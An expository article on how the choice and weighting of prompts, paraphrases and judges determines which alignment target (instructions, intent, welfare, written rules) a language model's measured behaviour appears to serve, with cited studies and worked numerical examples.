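# How the choice of prompts determines which alignment target is measured in a language model

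## What does it mean to measure an alignment target, and what is a prompt population?

A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A model's *alignment target* is whatever its behaviour is directed at serving, such as the user's literal instructions, the user's own good, or a set of rules that the developer wrote. People who build or study these models often want to know what that target is.

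Researchers usually infer the target from behaviour. They send the model many requests and ask which candidate target best fits the replies. Any resulting figure is an average over the requests they chose. Different requests can produce a different figure for the same model, and sometimes a different target fits best.

The word "alignment" does not specify a target. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, treat alignment as a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word has to say what they want to align and with what. They find three ideals in the machine-learning literature. The first is that a model's locally measurable behaviour matches its developer's intentions. The second is that deployed systems, in their social surroundings, meet some outside moral standard. The third concerns what a far more capable future system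 would optimise for and whether that would lead it to take over. Scoring replies to prompts gives evidence about measurable behaviour, but inferring what a system optimises for from that evidence requires further argument.

### The candidate targets

Most later discussions start from the list in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020). The paper distinguishes between an agent that does what I instruct it to do, what I intend, what is objectively best for me, or what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that. The list also includes two kinds of preference, which fall between what I intend and what is best for me. Each target addresses a fault in the one before it. Instructions can be followed too literally, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Intentions can rest on bad information or aim at harm. Stealing may be in my interest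 even though I have no right to do it.

Written rules are a newer candidate. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document's core is a chain of command, which gives every rule and instruction a level of authority. When two conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. Some rules hold whatever anyone says, but others are defaults that users, or developers who build products on the model, can override.

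Following such rules is different from acting on moral values. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. In its example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model complies by writing one. Opening the reply by asking the user to justify the venture ethically would be a violation, though many people would consider that reply more moral.

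On most requests, the differences between alignment targets do not matter. Suppose someone pastes in an email to a plumber and asks the model to correct the spelling. Instructions, intent, interests, written rules and moral values all call for a correctly spelled email, so an observer who sees the model produce one learns nothing about which of the five targets it was serving.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used language models to write requests that put two values in conflict. In one request, a manager who is presenting to the board in 30 minutes asks for a single punchy paragraph saying that moving to cloud computing will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. Here is one reading of what each target calls for.

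| Target | What it calls for on the cloud-savings request |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions | The paragraph as ordered, guarantee included |
| The user's intent | A paragraph that wins the board over, so perhaps a claim that survives the first hard question |
| The user's interests | A strong case without the guarantee, since the manager will have to answer for the number later |
| The developer's written rules | The paragraph as ordered, unless misleading the board falls among the harms for which the rules require something else |
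| Moral values | No false assurance to people who are about to spend the company's money |

A *conflict prompt* is a prompt on which two candidate targets call for different responses, so the same prompt can be a conflict prompt for one pair of targets and not for another. The tobacco request separates OpenAI's rules from some people's moral values, but not from the user's instructions, since the rules and the instructions both call for the plan. A single set of written rules can also contain a conflict. The October 2025 text of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes harmful instructions as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm.

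### From replies to a match score

A *prompt* is everything the model receives before it responds: the system message (standing instructions, usually from whoever built the product), the conversation so far, the output of any tools, and the latest request. The same request can therefore appear in different prompts. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe a developer who sets up a model as "HaikuBot", which must always answer with a single haiku, and a user who then asks for three to choose from. Under the chain of command, the model should write one haiku, but without the developer's message it should write three.

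When its trained parameters and settings are held constant, a model assigns a fixed probability to every possible response to a given prompt. The same prompt can produce different responses even though these probabilities stay the same. One of the settings, temperature, controls how random the responses are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering it merely to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour being studied.

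Any exact wording of a long reply is very improbable, so the analyst has to group wordings by meaning. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, which surveyed language models on moral dilemmas. They defined the probability of an action as the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that express it, and estimated it by sampling replies, sorting each into an action, and counting. For an alignment target, the analyst only has to sort replies into those the target calls for and those it does not.

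What remains is to average over prompts. A *prompt population* is a set of possible prompts together with a weight for each, the weights adding up to one. The *match score* of a model for a target is then

$$S_T(D) = \sum_{x} D(x)\, P\big(R(x) \in A_T(x)\big)$$

Here $T$ is the target, $D$ is the prompt population, and $D(x)$ is the weight of prompt $x$. $R(x)$ is the model's response to $x$, which varies from one try to the next, and $A_T(x)$ is the set of responses to $x$ that satisfy $T$. $P(R(x) \in A_T(x))$ is the probability that the model's response satisfies $T$. The $\sum$ means that we multiply this probability by the weight for each prompt and add up the results. A score of 1 means that the model always satisfies $T$ on every prompt with nonzero weight.

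Only $R$ in this formula depends on the model, and the analyst supplies $T$ and $D$. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) treats ordinary benchmark scores in nearly the same way. Each prompt has its own probability of a correct answer, and the score estimates the mean of those probabilities. The match score replaces "correct" with "called for by $T$".

A population can be divided into *strata*, groups of prompts of one kind. The match score is then the average of the strata's scores, weighted by each stratum's share of the population. Suppose a model does what the user's instructions call for with probability 0.98 on routine requests and 0.40 on requests like the manager's. If routine requests make up 95% of the population, the score is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 0.95. If each stratum makes up half the population, the same model scores 0.69.

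OpenAI's test of its written rules comes close to a match score. Guo and Wolfe assembled 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, sampled a reply to each, and had GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, grade the reply as compliant or not. GPT-5 Thinking was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own replies. It complied on 89% of the prompts, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking complied on 87%. The prompt population is these 596 prompts, weighted equally. They were written with the help of models and reviewed by researchers, and are mostly simple everyday scenarios with no trick questions. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores aren't weighted by importance or by how often such cases come up in real use.

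The 89% figure also does not establish that the model is aiming at the rules. A reply of one haiku fits the Model Spec, but it also fits a habit of obeying whichever instruction came first. Gabriel cites an old result from machine learning that any observed behaviour would be optimal under a large set of goals. He is discussing machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the difficulty seems to apply equally when people try to infer a model's goals from its behaviour. Conflict prompts rule out some of the possible goals, since only they can distinguish between two targets, but they still leave more than one.

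An alignment target must also be clear enough for someone to judge a language model's behaviour by it, a condition that *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) sets for any values used as a target. "Be good" does not meet this condition because it leaves $A_T(x)$ unspecified for most prompts.

### Too few prompts, and the wrong prompts

A measured match score can differ from the true score because the sample of prompts was too small or because the prompts came from the wrong population. An opinion poll with invented numbers illustrates the difference between these errors. In a large city, 60% of voters rent and 40% own their homes. If 70% of renters and 30% of owners support a rent cap, overall support is 54%.

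A pollster who calls 100 voters picked at random from the electoral roll will find support of about 54%, give or take 10 points. With 10,000 calls, the margin shrinks to about 1 point. Another pollster works from a list on which only 20% of people rent and support is 38%. More calls narrow her margin in the same way, but even with 10,000 her estimate stays about 16 points below support among all voters.

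If she knows from a census that renters are 60% of voters, she can correct for this by giving each renter's answer more weight and each owner's less. This works only if the renters on her list think like the renters who are not on it, and it can't work if the list has no renters.

Statisticians have worked out the small-sample error for language models in fair detail. Miller treats a test's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. For pass-or-fail scores, the standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is then $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, where $s$ is the observed score and $n$ is the number of questions. A score of 89% on 596 prompts has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points and a 95% margin of about 2.5 points. Using four times as many prompts would halve that margin.

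The formula assumes that the draws are independent, and related questions violate that assumption. Miller found that the correct standard error on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, was about three times the naive one. The Model Spec prompts average between two and three per clause, so their true margin of error may also be wider than the formula gives.

Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps, up to a point. Miller splits a score's variance into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to randomness in the answers, and repeated sampling reduces only the second. In his worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and sampling more cannot cut it by more than two thirds.

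This arithmetic gives the distance between a sample and the population it came from. It does not account for the other error, which arises when that population differs from the *reference population*, the one the researcher's claim is about. Pollsters have an electoral roll, but there is no such register for prompts. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that the distribution of prompts for a given use is usually not well defined. Researchers normally weight every test prompt equally, which amounts to assuming that the test is a fair sample of that distribution.

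There is often little reason to assume that a test's prompts represent the intended population. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), in which Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, found that 27% used convenience sampling for at least part of their material, meaning that they chose prompts that were easy to get. Tests can also leave out entire kinds of prompts. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, gives the example of extremely long chats, which can weaken a model's safeguards and which evaluations can fail to cover. A kind of prompt that is absent from the test has zero weight in the score, however common it is in use. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes that a benchmark can produce consistent scores while under-covering what it is supposed to measure, and recommends stating the intended population before interpreting a difference in scores.

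### The judge

Somebody, or some program, has to decide which responses belong in $A_T(x)$, and this is a source of error in its own right. Very often the judge is another language model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula for what an imperfect judge does to a score. If the true score is $\theta$, and the judge rightly passes a share $q_1$ of the good responses and rightly fails a share $q_0$ of the bad ones, the expected observed score is

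$$(q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

If a judge passes 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, a true score of 0.50 is measured as 0.60, and a true score of 0.90 is measured as 0.84. Adding test prompts makes the measured score more precise but doesn't remove this error. To correct it, one can have humans label a batch of the responses as well, use those labels to estimate the two pass rates, $q_0$ and $q_1$, and then solve the formula for the true score.

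That remedy treats the human label as the truth, which is reasonable for a sum or a spelling but much less clearly so for the cloud-savings paragraph. Zhang and colleagues gave three models from different companies the whole Model Spec and asked them to judge replies to requests of this sort. Any two of the judges agreed about 70% of the time. Agreement among all three was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles, so calibration cannot remove it until someone decides which reading is right. Guo and Wolfe partly addressed this by writing a short rubric for each prompt and checking its verdicts against human labels.

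Judge and prompts are separate sources of error, but they are easy to confuse because a judge is likely to do worse on conflict prompts than on routine ones. Suppose the judge above makes no errors on spelling corrections and has its 10% and 30% error rates only on requests like the manager's. The model's true scores on the two strata are still 0.98 and 0.40, but the observed scores will be 0.98 and 0.54, so a researcher comparing the strata will see a smaller drop than really occurred. Estimating the judge's error rates separately within each stratum fixes this, but using the same judge throughout does not. The correction matters most when two targets score nearly the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead, and the same arithmetic applies when comparing two targets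 as descriptions of one model.

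## Does averaging over paraphrases solve the problem?

Averaging results over several paraphrases of each question makes a score less dependent on any one phrasing. But the analyst still has to choose which phrasings to include and how much weight to give each, so the average describes only the model's responses to that weighted set of prompts.

### An average over question forms

Scherrer and colleagues worked out such an average for their survey of moral dilemmas. Their probability of an action, which they call the *action likelihood*, already groups together the many ways to word an answer. For the many ways to word a question, they define a *question form* $z$, which turns a question $q$ into a prompt $z(q)$ with different wording and the same meaning. Each form has a weight $p(z)$, and the weights add up to one. The *marginal action likelihood* of an action $a$ is then

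$$p(a \mid Z(q)) = \sum_{z \in Z} p(z)\, p(a \mid z(q))$$

where $Z$ is the set of forms. It is the probability that the model chooses $a$ when someone picks a form at random, according to the weights, and asks the question that way.

The survey itself used three templates, called A/B, Repeat and Compare, and presented the two actions in both orders under each, making six forms. It sampled five replies per form for clear-cut dilemmas and ten for ambiguous ones, then averaged the results over the six forms with equal weight.

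Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to weight the question forms equally. They write that a natural distribution over these forms is hard to establish because it would require a model of how a typical user asks. The analyst therefore has to choose $p(z)$, and different choices can lead to different inferences.

Putting this average inside a match score shows how much it leaves open. If $D(q)$ is the weight of a question, the score becomes

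$$S_T = \sum_{q} D(q) \sum_{z \in Z} p(z)\, P\big(R(z(q)) \in A_T(z(q))\big)$$

Averaging over paraphrases evens out differences in how each question is worded, but it doesn't change which situations the test covers. If no question makes the model choose between following a manager's orders and being honest with the board, rewording every question sixty ways still won't test that choice.

### When the forms disagree

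An average of 0.5 can come from a model that is equally likely to choose either action under every wording, or from one whose choice depends entirely on the wording. Scherrer and colleagues use two further measures to distinguish these cases. The average entropy measures how uncertain the model is within each form. For two actions, it runs from 0, when the model always makes the same choice, to 1, when it is equally likely to choose either. Consistency is 1 minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are) between each form's probabilities and the overall average. The two invented models below have the same marginal action likelihood.

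| Model | Probability of the action under six forms | Average | Average entropy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 under all six | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Swayed by wording | 1 under three, 0 under three | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scherrer and colleagues admit that the lower row is hard to interpret. A model in that row seems to hold a definite view, but that view changes with how the question is asked. In their 2023 survey, several small OpenAI models were confident and inconsistent even on easy dilemmas, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian. Their answers changed with the order of the options and the template used. Those models are long out of date, but the same pattern still occurs.

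Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found it in much newer models. They wrote 18 dilemmas, such as candour against care and consistency against mercy, and required a one-letter answer, A or B. They gave each dilemma in Korean to nine models from five companies, 40 times per model, and swapped the labels on the two options in half of the trials. Testers use this swap, called *counterbalancing*, to keep a preference for one position from looking like a preference for one option.

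If a model always picks the same letter regardless of which option it labels, averaging over both orders of the options will show it choosing each one half the time. On a dilemma about fairness and aggregate benefit, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in 20 out of 20 draws under both orders. Its average for fairness was therefore 0.50, the same as a perfectly balanced model would get.

Researchers often summarise such results with an index of how strongly a model commits to its choices. Won and colleagues took the distance of each dilemma's average from 0.5, doubled it, and averaged over the dilemmas, so that 0 looks like neutrality and 1 like full commitment. They also counted the dilemmas on which a model's usual letter stayed the same when the labels were swapped. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.95 and never kept its letter, Opus scored 0.34 and kept it on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash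 scored 0.06 and kept it on all 18.

An indifferent model would by chance give the same majority letter under both orders on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas. Won and colleagues therefore treat the position bias as established for DeepSeek and Opus, but not for Claude Sonnet 5, which gave the same letter on 9.

The index and the count are also related arithmetically, because a dilemma that a model answers by letter adds almost nothing to the index. Better evidence comes from measuring the same models again under other conditions. Won and colleagues first tested Opus through Anthropic's command-line program, which supplies its own system message. When they used the plain API instead, Opus's commitment score rose from 0.34 to 0.66, and it kept its letter on 7 dilemmas. When Opus could reason before answering, it scored 0.64 and kept its letter on 4. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.06 to 0.63 when it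 could reason. Won and colleagues argue only that the low scores reflected a habit of keeping the same letter, and so were not evidence of neutrality. They don't present the higher scores as the models' true values.

Refusals can produce the same misleading figure. Through the plain interface, Opus declined to give a letter on 74 of 720 draws. Won and colleagues dropped these draws, but Scherrer and colleagues entered 0.5 whenever a model gave no valid answer under a form, so a refusal counted as an even split. Scherrer and colleagues' consistency measure would at least detect a model that always answers B, because it compares the answers under the two option orders before averaging them.

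Won and colleagues then translated the dilemmas into English and repeated the test on the eight models other than DeepSeek. The probability of choosing a given option shifted by about 0.20 on average (0.15 to 0.26 across models), and the favoured option changed on two to six of the 18 dilemmas. With 40 draws in each language, sampling noise alone would give an average shift of at most about 0.09. One comparison gave the same result in both languages, with Opus less committed than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Won and colleagues also describe Opus as the least committed Anthropic model in both languages, but in their English results Sonnet scored 0.81 and Opus 0.82, so Opus at best tied with Sonnet.

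These one-letter answers to dilemmas that the researchers wrote themselves record what a model reports it would choose. To treat them as evidence of an alignment target, we would also have to infer that the model favours candour over care when it's helping someone. The answers do show that averaging over a nuisance variable, such as option order, can produce a number that doesn't describe the model under either order.

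### Equal weights depend on how one counts

Anyone who wants a single profile for both languages has to decide how much each language counts. Equal weights seem fair, but adding a Japanese version would reduce each language's weight from a half to a third.

In a hypothetical dilemma, a user wants one thing and a developer's rule requires another. The model sides with the user with probability 0.80 when it answers with a letter, 0.60 when it writes out its choice, and 0.20 when it answers yes or no to whether siding with the user is better. The uniform average is 0.53, so the model seems to side with the user more often than not. Adding two rewordings of the yes-or-no prompt, each also with probability 0.20, lowers the average to 0.40, so the model now seems to side with the developer's rule more often than not.

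The model is the same and both averages are uniform. The only difference is that the yes-or-no wording went from one third of the weight to three fifths. If the other two forms share the remaining weight equally, the average drops below 0.5 once the yes-or-no wording has more than two fifths of the weight.

Consistency over the original three forms is 0.81 for this dilemma, well above the 0.6 cutoff Scherrer and colleagues use for a consistent model, so it would have given little warning.

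If each kind of form gets equal weight, split among its rewordings, the average still depends on how the forms are grouped into kinds. Treating the letter, full-choice and yes-or-no forms as three kinds brings the average back to 0.53. But the forms could equally be grouped into two kinds, since asking for a letter and asking for the choice in full both call for a decision, while the yes-or-no form calls for a judgement. With half the weight on each of these kinds, the average is 0.45.

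Philosophers of probability have long known this difficulty. Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of cases that favour it divided by the number of all cases, provided that the cases are equally possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* explains that this means dividing the possibilities into cases and giving each the same probability. Keynes named the rule behind this the *principle of indifference* in 1921. His version was roughly that if you know of no reason to favour one alternative over another, you should give them equal probabilities.

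Norton's *Problems for Probability* describes Keynes's own counterexample to the principle of indifference. You haven't seen a certain book and know nothing about its colour. You have no more reason to expect red than not-red, so red gets probability 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get 1/2, and the three probabilities add up to 3/2. Red could be one case out of two or one out of twenty, depending on how you divide up the colours, and the principle gives no rule for dividing them.

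One reply is to use the finest division available, which for prompts would mean giving equal weight to every distinct string of text that asks the question. Long-winded phrasings would then dominate the average because there are more of them than short ones, so this would be an odd population to score.

Norton shows that the problem also arises with a small, finite set. He supposes that someone has picked a square from a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, in rows of one, three, five, three and one. If the five rows are equally likely, the single squares at the top and bottom each have probability 1/5. Both are in the central column, so that column has probability at least 2/5. But the columns are arranged just like the rows, and if they are equally likely, the central column has probability only 1/5. Similarly, if a set of prompts covers several templates and languages but lacks some combinations,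 giving each template equal weight may make it impossible to give each language equal weight.

Norton argues that the principle conflates two claims. The first, which seems right, is that you shouldn't prefer one possibility without a reason. The second is that you must therefore give the possibilities equal probabilities, which doesn't follow. By this reasoning, an analyst with no grounds for any weights in the dilemma above would do better to report that the model sides with the user with a probability between 0.20 and 0.80, depending on the form, than to report 0.53.

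Keynes, though, was asking what to believe about an unseen book, whereas the weights on question forms help define what is being measured and needn't reflect ignorance. If a claim is about the users of a certain product, and someone can count how often they use each phrasing, those counts supply the weights. Analysts fall back on equal weights when they have no such counts.

### Reporting the whole distribution

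If no set of weights is clearly best, researchers can report the spread of scores across wordings as well as the mean. Measuring the full spread takes a lot of computation, since 100 templates and 1,000 questions make 100,000 prompts. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the spread from a small fraction of the answers.

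PromptEval borrows a technique from educational testing. In its simplest version, each template $i$ has a number $\theta_i$ for how much it helps the model, and each question $j$ has a number $\beta_j$ for how hard it is. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The analyst runs a small sample of template–question pairs, chosen so that every template and every question comes up about equally often, and fits these numbers to the results. The fitted formula then predicts the results for the remaining pairs. Combining these predictions with the observed answers gives an estimated score for each template, and so a distribution of scores. Maia Polo and colleagues tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They could estimate the distribution over 100 templates by having the model answer about as many questions as in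 two runs of the exam with one template. Estimating the tails takes more data than estimating the median.

The distribution of scores across prompts gives information that the mean leaves out. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert at writing prompts could get, and the 5th as what a user without that skill might get. For an alignment target, a low 5th percentile would mean that the model fails to follow the target under some ordinary-looking phrasings, even if it follows it well on average.

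The spread can matter a lot for some comparisons and very little for others. Among 15 open models, all now old, the same one ranked first on the whole exam under every template. But within a single subject, the gap between a model's best and worst template was typically around 10 percentage points. Maia Polo and colleagues also varied the instructions given to a model acting as judge, again in 100 ways, and the ranking of the four models it judged changed under 36% of those instructions.

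But a percentile also depends on how many templates of each kind are included. In the invented dilemma, the median falls from 0.60 over three forms to 0.20 over five, a larger change than in the mean. The lowest and highest scores stay at 0.20 and 0.80 because duplicates can't affect them, but one new form of a different kind could. To get their 100 judge templates, Maia Polo and colleagues generated 10,000 with ChatGPT and deleted those that were too similar to each other. This is a sensible guard against duplicates, but it requires researchers to choose a similarity cutoff instead of weights.

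Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the set of templates is now the main difficulty, though they add that any single template matters less when there are many. Using many templates does reduce the effect of quirks in individual ones, but it doesn't remove a bias that they all share. If one chatbot wrote them all in the same polite register, for instance, adding more templates from that chatbot would only give a more precise estimate for polite requests.

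PromptEval also assumes that a template that helps on one question helps on all of them. That may be reasonable for exam questions, but with conflict prompts, a template could push the model towards the user's wishes on one dilemma and away from them on another. The predictions for untested pairs of templates and dilemmas could then be wrong.

### Which rewordings ask the same question?

All of this assumes that the forms in $Z$ have the same meaning, which has to be checked. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) checked this carefully. A model rewrote each of 285 dilemmas once, under instructions to keep every physical detail, every number and the order of the options, and to add no moral rules. Two other models then compared each rewrite with the original, which left 262 pairs. The researchers read 50 themselves and found no change of meaning. Across four models, they detected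 no reliable shift in how often a model prioritized the living subject.

That is good evidence that careful paraphrase need not change a result. But it covers only a narrow class of rewordings, because the rules excluded reordering the options, which is where Won and colleagues found problems.

With looser rules the results are more mixed. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) asked models whether a scenario encouraged or discouraged each of ten values, and varied the prompt, including how it defined the values. With textbook definitions, 92% of answers matched the most common one, compared with 98% when the definitions described observable behaviour. Most of the disagreement was over how strongly a value applied, rather than whether the scenario encouraged or discouraged it. But a textbook definition of benevolence and a list of benevolent acts may not mean quite the same thing,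 so some of the disagreement may be because the models correctly treated them as different questions.

A shift in scores alone doesn't show what the rewording changed. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) distinguishes prompts that change the interpretation of the input from prompts that make some of its information more prominent. A rewording that looks like a paraphrase can do either. Changes of context, such as placing a question in a described situation, go further than rewording. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that they shift a model's expressed values systematically rather than just adding noise.

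Whether two wordings are equivalent can also depend on the alignment target. Suppose the manager who wants the cloud-savings paragraph writes "Could you say that we will definitely save 50%?" instead of "Say that we will definitely save 50%." The question may be a polite order, or she may really be asking whether the claim is safe to make. If the target is moral values, the difference hardly matters, since the board should not get a false assurance either way. But it may matter a good deal if the target is her intent, because a reply that warns her against the guarantee fits the question much better than the order.

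In the notation of the match score, two forms are equivalent for a target $T$ when $A_T(z(q))$ is the same set of responses for both. If the model's probability of giving a response in that set differs between equivalent forms, the wording has affected how well the model matches $T$. If the forms are not equivalent, a change in behaviour may be correct under $T$.

Suppose a model writes the guarantee with probability 0.80 when she orders it and 0.20 when she asks. Averaging gives 0.50. A model that served her intent would behave roughly this way, but it would get a lower consistency score than a model that ignored the difference between the two wordings. An analyst comparing intent with moral values as descriptions of this model would do better to put the wordings in separate strata and report a score for each.

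## How can two prompt populations give one model different targets?

Two analysts can score the same model accurately on the same strata and still disagree about its target because they weight the strata differently. The following example uses invented numbers to show how.

### One model, two populations

An analyst is comparing two targets. Under the *instruction target*, $I$, the model does as the user instructs. Under the *welfare target*, $W$, it does what is best for everyone affected, including the user. She sorts prompts into three strata:

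- Routine requests, such as correcting the spelling in an email. Both targets call for the same reply.
- Harmful requests, which would hurt third parties. A restaurant owner asks for ten fake one-star reviews of the restaurant across the road. $I$ calls for the reviews, and $W$ calls for a refusal.
- Unwise requests, which would hurt the user. Someone who is furious after a meeting asks for a resignation letter to send tonight, having mentioned that he has no other job and that his rent is due on Friday. $I$ calls for the letter, and $W$ calls for a reply that brings up the rent first.

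She has two prompt populations. The everyday population is meant to resemble real use. The red-team population resembles a test set written by a red team, people who attack a model to find its faults.

| Stratum | Probability of matching $I$ | Probability of matching $W$ | Everyday weight | Red-team weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Harmful | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.8 |
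| Unwise | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.2 |

In the everyday population, the match scores are

$$S_I = 0.97 \times 0.98 + 0.005 \times 0.10 + 0.025 \times 0.95 \approx 0.975$$

$$S_W = 0.97 \times 0.98 + 0.005 \times 0.90 + 0.025 \times 0.05 \approx 0.956$$

In the red-team population, they are

$$S_I = 0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.27$$

$$S_W = 0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.73$$

So the instruction target fits better on prompts from everyday use, but the welfare target does on the red-team prompts. All four scores are correct, and the model's probabilities are the same in both cases.

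Subtracting one score from the other shows what decides the order. If $h$ is the weight of harmful requests and $u$ is the weight of unwise ones, then

$$S_I - S_W = (0.10 - 0.90)\,h + (0.95 - 0.05)\,u = -0.80\,h + 0.90\,u$$

The share of routine requests doesn't affect which target leads, because both targets score the same on them. $I$ leads when $0.90u > 0.80h$, or when there are more than 8 unwise requests for every 9 harmful ones. $I$ leads in the everyday population, which has 45 for every 9, but not in the red-team population, which has just over 2 for every 9.

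The direction of the gap between $W$ and $I$ depends on which kinds of conflict prompt a population contains, and in what proportion. The share of routine requests affects only the gap's size. The red-team set lacks routine requests, but if they made up 97% of it and the rest kept its mix of four harmful requests to one unwise, $W$ would still lead, by 0.973 to 0.959. Removing every routine request from the everyday population likewise leaves $I$ ahead, by 0.81 to 0.19.

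The ranking can also change within everyday use. If 2.5% of requests are unwise, $W$ ranks first once harmful requests exceed about 2.8% of the total. That is between five and six times their share in the example, but still a small share of all requests.

### When reweighting can reverse the order

The same subtraction works for any two targets and any number of strata. Let $d_j$ be the first target's score in stratum $j$ minus the second's, and let $w_j$ be the stratum's weight. The overall gap is then

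$$\sum_j w_j\, d_j$$

*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) uses this formula to compare two systems on a weighted mixture of strata. The formula can also compare how well two targets describe one system. Weights are never negative, so if every $d_j$ is positive, the gap is positive whatever the weights. If one $d_j$ is positive and another is negative, the gap can have either sign, depending on which of those two strata gets nearly all the weight. Reweighting can therefore reverse the order of two targets only if each fits better than the other in at least one stratum.

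An analyst who finds such a pair of strata still needs to know whether any plausible weights would produce the reversal. Suppose she knows only that harmful requests make up between 0.2% and 1% of use, and unwise ones between 1% and 4%. The gap is a linear function of the weights, so its largest and smallest values occur at the corners of this range, and she only has to check those. Hait uses this property to cover a whole set of possible mixtures at once. At the corner least favourable to $I$, where both kinds of request are at 1%, $I$ leads by only 0.001, so it leads throughout the range. If harmful requests could reach 1.2%, the gap at that corner would be slightly negative and the order would be uncertain.

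Such reversals occur in real comparisons of models. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) tested models acting as judges in eight languages, and 7 of the 15 pairs of models switched order between languages. In one pair, GPT-4o scored 35.63 points above GPT-5.4 in English and 11.25 points below it in Spanish. In a test with only those two languages, GPT-5.4 would have the higher overall score if Spanish had more than about 76% of the weight. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that adding selected kinds of prompts moved models by up to 15 places on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two replies. These results are about the order of models, so expecting similar reversals between targets is an inference, though the arithmetic is the same.

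### A target with a condition

The invented model fits $I$ badly on harmful requests and $W$ badly on unwise ones, so a combination of the two may describe the model better. The *conditional target*, $C$, is "follow the user's instructions unless that would harm third parties, and in that case do what is best for everyone affected". The model matches $C$ with probability 0.98 on routine requests, 0.90 on harmful ones and 0.95 on unwise ones. In each stratum, the score for $C$ equals the higher of the scores for $I$ and $W$.

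The gaps are now

$$S_C - S_I = 0.80\,h \qquad\qquad S_C - S_W = 0.90\,u$$

Neither can be negative, so $C$ fits at least as well as either simpler target, however these strata are weighted. $C$ scores 0.979 in the everyday population and 0.91 in the red-team population. The analysts who disagreed about $I$ and $W$ could both accept $C$.

Weights still affect how large the lead is. *Reflection on modern methods* (Thurber, Thandrayen and colleagues, 2021) compared death rates in Australia in 2016 across ten age groups, and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people had a higher rate than non-Indigenous people in every group. Statisticians get one figure for each population by averaging its age-specific rates with a shared set of age weights, so the Indigenous figure is higher whichever weights they use. The Indigenous rate was 1.61 times the non-Indigenous rate with weights from the whole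 Australian population, and 2.05 times with weights from the much younger Indigenous population.

The crude rates, or deaths divided by population, give the opposite order. They were 414 per 100,000 for Indigenous people and 665 for non-Indigenous people, a ratio of 0.62. Each crude rate uses its own population's age mix, and the Indigenous population has a smaller share of old people. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that goes one way in every subgroup reverses overall. *Simpson's Paradox*, a philosophical article, attributes such reversals to skewed weights.

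A target that fits at least as well as another in every stratum can still get a lower score if an analyst scores the two on different benchmarks. Suppose she scores $I$ on the everyday population and gets 0.975, then scores $C$ on the red-team population and gets 0.91. She would conclude that the model is better described as following instructions without exception, even though $C$ fits at least as well in every stratum. This can't happen when both targets are scored on the same prompts, because each stratum then has the same weight in both scores.

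### Can enough conditions fit anything?

The guarantee that no weights reverse the order also depends on how the analyst divided the prompts into strata. Suppose that seven in eight harmful requests would hurt individuals, and the model always does what $W$ calls for on those. The rest would hurt large companies, and on those the model does what $W$ calls for with probability 0.2 and otherwise follows the instruction. The average probability of doing what $W$ calls for on harmful requests is still 0.90. But if more than five in eight harmful requests would hurt large companies, $I$ would fit the harmful stratum better than $C$.

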